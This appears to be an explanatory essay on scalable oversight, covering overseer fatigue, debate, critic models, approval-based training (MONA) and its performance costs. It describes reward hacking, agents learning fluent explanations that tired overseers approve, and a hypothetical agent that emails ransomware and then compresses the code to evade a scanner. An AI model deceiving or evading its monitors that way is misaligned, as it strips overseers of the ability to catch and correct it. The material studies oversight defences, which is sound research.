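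Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising AI agents gradually weakens the abilities it requires. An agent produces plans, reasoning and requests for permission faster than a person can read them, so she starts to approve requests without paying close attention. She also loses the knowledge she would need to spot a mistake, because she no longer does the work herself. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar effect as an irony of automation, because operators become less prepared for a machine's failures as the machine becomes more capable.

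This position paper presents no experiment of its own. Some of the evidence it cites is observed behaviour. For example, experienced developers overseeing coding agents treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Other evidence is weaker, including developers' own reports of losing concentration and an early study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of this evidence measures how an overseer's error rate changes over months of supervising agents.

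Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. A tired overseer approves fluent explanations quickly, developers count the approvals as successes, and further training makes the agent's explanations smoother and easier to skim, which encourages her to read even less. This can happen without anyone intending it or the agent planning it. Short-sighted training would not obviously break the loop, because at every step the agent is learning what the overseer approves at that time. The people whose ratings train the model of Hugh get tired, unlike Christiano's imagined Hugh, who has a staff and plenty of time.

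They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that she has to authorize as it works. The difference is real, but we can't infer from it how large the decline will be.

### Help for overseers

Christiano's challenger, which objects to another learner's proposals, was an early way to supply arguments against a plan. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, so each can strengthen its case by exposing what the other leaves out. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested this on reading questions from the same collection that Wen and colleagues used. Only the debaters could read the passages that the questions were about. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the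 time after a debate, compared with 60% without any help. For language-model judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

Khan and colleagues also found that making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. Persuasiveness seems to be much less dangerous when both sides have it, but a planner that is scored by approval and presents its own plan has no opponent. A debate needs an opponent who gains by attacking the plan and can find its flaws. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) reports less consistent results across a wider range of tasks. Model judges answered better with debate than unaided when the debaters had read something the judge had not, but results on other tasks were mixed.

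A single model can also write a critique for the overseer to read. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) trained a model to criticize code. When the code contained mistakes that language models had made naturally, raters preferred the model's critiques to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time. The model sometimes reported bugs that weren't there, but people working with it did so less often than the model alone and caught about as many real bugs. An overseer with such a critic might well catch mistakes that a tired reviewer would miss, but the tests used code with known faults, not code from a system trained to get past the critic.

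Overseers can also divide a judgement into smaller questions, as Ought recommends for reasoning in general. Each question is then easier, but the overseer may miss how the parts fit together, as with the harmless-looking steps of plan C. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that overseers of agents see a complete piece of work at once, with machines checking whatever doesn't need human judgement. The programmers in the study by Wen and colleagues could break up their task by writing tests and running the code, but they still misjudged 45.7% of the programs after training.

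Mitchell and colleagues list many other aids for overseers, such as writing down their own view before seeing the agent's, taking breaks, rotating jobs, and regularly doing the work without AI. They don't measure how much any of these helps people oversee agents. They also note early evidence that people dislike systems designed to make them rely on AI less.

Developers can measure an overseer's reliability by planting known errors among an agent's proposals and counting how many she approves. If she catches all of 300 planted errors, they can be about 95% confident that she misses fewer than 1% of errors like those. Showing in the same way that she misses fewer than one in a million would take about three million planted errors. The planted errors would also have to resemble those a planner finds when searching for approval. In the first row of the results from Wen and colleagues, evaluators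 accepted 41% of the wrong answers before the model was trained on ratings and 65% afterwards, so a test with ordinary mistakes would have considerably overstated how reliably they judged the trained model's answers.

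## What approval scoring costs in performance

An overseer can make fewer mistakes by rejecting whatever she doesn't understand, but then she also rejects some good plans. The hospital manager can't see why the unfamiliar scheduling rule (plan B) works, so she prefers the evening clinics (plan A), and the hospital loses 20 percentage points.

Christiano describes the general limit in his 2014 essay on Arbital. The agent, Arthur, takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and the overseer, Hugh, so the less able of the two limits performance. In chess, for example, a player should choose moves for how good they are rather than for how good Hugh thinks they are. If Arthur can predict exactly what Hugh would say, it does what Hugh would have told it to do, and any extra intelligence is wasted. One of Christiano's three biggest concerns was that such an agent might not be as useful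 as one with goals unless its overseer was extremely powerful, though he was cautiously optimistic.

### Move 37

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the loss with the board game Go. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol. Top players at first took AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game for a blunder, but after the game they recognized it as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent trained with MONA would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because no human overseer could have predicted how much it would help.

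Because the rules of Go define winning exactly, AlphaGo could safely learn moves that nobody understood. When the reward might be flawed, people often can't tell whether a baffling move is a discovery or a bad move that the reward overrates.

Filan, who follows computer Go, doubts that move 37 is a good example. Video of the match shows Lee returning to the board and thinking hard about the move. The commentators found it unusual but seemed to follow it. A good amateur would probably have rated it low, but the best professionals of the time might have rated it highly. Filan thinks some of the opening moves introduced by Go programs are more convincing examples. People thought these moves were bad until they had followed the play about ten moves further, in a game that typically lasts about 200. An overseer who looks ahead before rating a move can therefore appreciate moves she would reject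 at first sight.

Filan suggested measuring the loss in performance directly by training a Go program on the approval of a good amateur and seeing how far it surpasses the amateur. Lindner liked the idea. He expected such a program to miss some exceptional moves but thought it might still become much stronger than any human.

### How an agent can surpass its overseer

Lindner is optimistic partly because, in his own work, he finds it much easier to judge a research proposal than to come up with one, and he often approves of students' ideas that he would not have had himself. An agent that searches for proposals he would approve of could therefore do better research than he does. He claims only that it might be good enough to automate much of the research on AI safety, not that it would match the best agent that training on outcomes could produce.

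The planner can also explain its plan to the manager. She gives plan B a 30% chance of cutting waiting by 40 points, but she would prefer it to the clinics' 20-point cut if an explanation raised her estimate above 50%. Farquhar and colleagues allow the agent to explain an action before the overseer rates it, but they warn that this can make single-step reward hacking more likely.

She could instead ask a research team to study the rule. Such a review can take much longer than the agent's own decision, because developers can collect ratings in advance and train on them later. But the manager also has to think the review is worth its cost. If it would settle the matter for certain, she expects

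$$0.3 \times 40 + 0.7 \times 20 = 26$$

points with the review and 20 without it, so she would give up at most 6 points to get it. A planner that knows the rule works can see that the review would gain 20. Her ignorance makes her undervalue the review as well as the plan.

Christiano points out that an overseer who costs ten times as much to run as the agent need not make the whole system expensive if developers ask for ratings on fewer than one action in ten. The agent then has to learn from fewer ratings.

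In an appendix, Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA can do better than copying the overseer. Suppose she has her own way of doing a task, π, and would earn a total reward of $V_\pi(s)$ on average if she started from situation s. She rates each action by how well she would do if she took over immediately afterwards. The MONA agent then chooses

$$\pi_{\text{MONA}}(s) = \arg\max_a \left( r^I(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[V_\pi(s')] \right)$$

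where s′ is the situation after the action. The agent can always choose what she would have done, so its choice is at least as good as hers. It then does the same at every later step instead of handing over to her. A standard result, the policy improvement theorem, shows that in every situation

$$V_{\text{MONA}}(s) \ge V_\pi(s)$$

An agent that perfectly imitated the overseer would only perform as well as she does. A hypothetical two-step task shows how an agent scored by her approval can outperform her, and what it still misses.

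| First step | Result if the overseer finishes | Best possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Her usual step | 10 | 10 |
| A small change | 12 | 15 |
| A radical change | 5 | 30 |

The imitator earns 10. The MONA agent makes the small change because the overseer could get 12 from there, then finds a better second step than hers and earns 15. It doesn't try the radical change because she wouldn't know how to continue from it. She could rate that change at 30 if she could foresee how well the agent would continue, but that is much harder to predict than her own work.

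The proof assumes accurate ratings and perfect training, and it doesn't show how large the improvement will be. It also concerns the measured reward, which may be flawed. Accurate ratings are hard to get, and in Heath's short trials the best agent with learned approval did the intended task only 11.9% of the time.

### Approved assistants for the overseer

Christiano's main proposal for raising the limit is bootstrapping, in which agents the overseer already approves of help her judge stronger ones. A weak agent that thinks for a long time can oversee a slightly smarter agent, which then helps oversee the next, and so on until the available technology, not the overseer's ability, sets the limit.

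Before rating an action, Hugh could question other copies of Arthur, and he would oversee their answers the same way, with help from further copies. Developers would train Arthur on the resulting ratings. Arthur would be a poor assistant at first, but the ratings would improve as Arthur did. Arthur could also advise on how to choose a better overseer, or oversee its own successor.

With such help, the hospital manager might not need to understand the whole scheduling rule. One assistant could check whether it ever leaves a clinic room empty, and another could look for patients who would wait longer. The manager would then combine their answers.

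This works only if the overseer and her assistants can together judge what the next agent proposes, which requires access to the information behind the proposal. If the agent bases its proposal on a pattern in the hospital's records that none of them can see, the manager still can't judge it. Christiano concedes that approval-directed agents are not competitive by default unless this problem, called informed oversight, is solved.

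The assistants also have to give honest and competent help, because their mistakes affect the ratings that train the next agent. If each generation independently has a 99% chance of passing on sound judgement, the chance that 20 generations in a row succeed is 82%. At 95% per generation, it is 36%. The true chance could be higher if later overseers correct earlier mistakes, or lower if one mistake makes the next more likely.

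Finally, each generation has to add enough to the overseer's ability. If every generation adds 10 points to some measure of that ability, ten generations add 100. But if the first adds 10 and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total never reaches 20. Christiano's argument doesn't establish which case is closer to the truth, and the answer may differ between kinds of work.

### Byrnes's case that the cost is prohibitive

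In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, Byrnes imagines two companies. One audits its AI's proposed steps before the AI takes them, and the other does whatever makes its AI most powerful. He thinks the gap in capability between the two AIs might have been zero when he wrote, or might even have favoured the first company. But he expects the gap to become very large once AI can transform the world, when the first company's AI might be unable to do anything significant.

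Approval scoring can lower performance partly because the auditor hasn't been working on the project. Suppose an AI that is designing an airplane proposes to email the bolt supplier and ask at what temperature the factory tempers its steel. This may be an excellent question, but the auditor can't tell without knowing a great deal about the design and about metallurgy. She has to be able to pick this proposal out of 1,000 or even a million similar ones as the only one that helps, rather than just confirm that it is reasonable, because the AI is optimizing only for the audit and not for getting the airplane built.

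She could learn that by redoing much of the project herself. If each such audit took an engineer a month, 10,000 would take more than 800 years of work.

Byrnes also expects these AIs to be bad at finding things out. In his example, an AI working on lidar asks to buy a laser safety standard for $225 because it isn't sure how to calculate a legal limit. The auditor can't tell whether it is really unsure. It may already know the answer and have learned that careful-sounding requests get high ratings. She can ask herself whether she would be unsure in its place, but she and the AI know different things. Training therefore favours questions that seem useful to her over questions that fill gaps in the AI's knowledge.

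Byrnes's remaining reason is that the AI can't act on an understanding of the world that its supervisor lacks, as move 37 illustrates. He returns to this in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, where an AI that is trying to invent new nanotechnology considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". The AI is supposed to evaluate this idea with a learned model of its supervisor, but she doesn't know what the phrase means. Byrnes expects systems built by Christiano's bootstrapping to have about as much effect as search engines on whether superintelligent AI will kill everyone.

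A commenter on that post asked whether the same problem leads the most brilliant people to choose mathematics, where others can check their work, over philosophy and long-term strategy. Byrnes thought this was part of the explanation but pointed out that some people simply love numbers. If the commenter is right, how much approval scoring hurts performance depends heavily on the field, because overseers could check a surprising proof before approving it but would have no comparable test for a surprising strategy.

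The argument about the bolts is weaker for an AI that starts with good habits. A language model has learned from the writing of many engineers and may ask the right question without being rewarded for it. If the auditor can't distinguish two proposals, her ratings don't change those habits. Byrnes, whose argument assumes a brain-like AI, says his conclusions may not apply to language models. He also worries that his objections have good answers that he didn't try hard enough to find. But he has in mind work that no person has done, and habits learned from people are less useful there.

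### How results reach the overseer anyway

Overseers learn from results in ordinary life. A manager who has seen five scheduling rules succeed will think better of the sixth, even if she can't explain why any of them worked. Christiano considers this kind of reasoning too important to leave out. An agent that relies on the overseer's judgement is at a disadvantage if a model trained on past results could predict that a plan will succeed and she can't. But he admits that if she reasons from past results, the risks of training on outcomes can appear even when she rates every action in advance.

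One of his readers gave the example of someone protecting a computer network with an imperfect attack detector. They try several defences, and one happens to make the detector miss a real attack. They conclude that this defence works and use it more. The person has learned to fool the detector even though nobody trained an AI on outcomes.

The hospital manager could learn in the same way from other hospitals' reports, which might raise her opinion of plan B and so recover the lost 20 points. But if she sees only recorded waiting lists, she will also conclude from the same reports that "record validation" (plan D) works.

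How quickly this happens depends on how much she trusts the figures. Suppose that after each round she moves her rating of a plan a fraction λ of the way towards its measured result m:

$$A_{k+1} = (1-\lambda)A_k + \lambda m$$

After k rounds, measured results make up a share $1-(1-\lambda)^k$ of the overseer's rating. If λ is 0.1, that share is 65% after ten rounds and 90% after 22. By then her ratings mostly reflect earlier measured results, even though she rated each plan before seeing its outcome.

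Under MONA, the agent still has no reason to stage a success this month for better ratings next month. But if a misleading type of plan happens to produce good figures, her ratings for that type will rise, and training will then favour it. She can slow this by asking how each result came about before she learns from it, but that takes time and requires some of the understanding she was missing.

### What developers do now

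Developers already train many AI systems on results. In his 2025 interview with Filan, Lindner said that reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, often receive a reward only at the end. Two of the newer methods for rating individual steps of language-model agents, published in 2025 and 2026, also use results. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the leading developers' training depends on checked outcomes, because the developers keep many details secret. Even Farquhar and colleagues describe some details of their reinforcement learning procedure as proprietary.

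In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because they thought those systems were too weak and their uses too low-stakes to justify giving up useful strategies that people don't understand. They advised developers to improve their monitoring first and to correct the reward whenever they noticed a hack. That works only if developers notice the hack, can fix it without breaking the agent, and can replace the agent before it does serious harm.

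Farquhar and colleagues made an exception for cases where developers can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and don't trust their monitor to catch them all. Suppose an agent trained to earn money discovers that it can do so by emailing ransomware. A scanner detects the malicious code, and the developers penalize the agent. Ordinary training may then teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. They compare this to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. MONA wouldn't teach the agent to do this, because compressing the code wouldn't make the step look more useful to the overseer.

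Their advice was based on what agents could do in early 2025, so it doesn't automatically apply to more capable ones.

### Whether competition leaves room for the cost

Approval scoring sometimes improves the actual work. In the programming experiment, the MONA agents scored lower but wrote better programs. Lindner thinks MONA could plausibly improve performance in the near term. He expects collecting the approval ratings to cost more than the simpler training saves, although in some experiments the ratings helped agents find good first steps sooner.

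A company might still make the wrong choice in such a case, because it sees the measured reward before it sees how well the programs work. If it compares agents by their scores, it will pick the one that cheats. If customers kept finding broken programs, the company would eventually have a reason to reconsider.

Choosing approval over outcomes is harder when outcomes are easy to check and training on them produces a more capable agent. In one discussion, Christiano saw no reason for an approval-directed agent to be at a serious disadvantage to one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. But a company that can't solve informed oversight would have to sell a weaker product than its competitors.

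A company may refuse to use approval scoring even when the total benefit to everyone exceeds the cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that approval scoring costs a company $10 million in lost performance and reduces the chance of a disastrous hack by one percentage point. The hack would cost the company $200 million and other people $5 billion. The company trains on outcomes because its own expected saving from approval scoring is only $2 million, although the expected saving for everyone is $52 million. If the company were liable for the full damage, it would have a financial reason to use approval scoring. Requiring all developers to use it would remove the advantage of competitors who train on outcomes, but customers would still lose the good plans that no overseer could understand.
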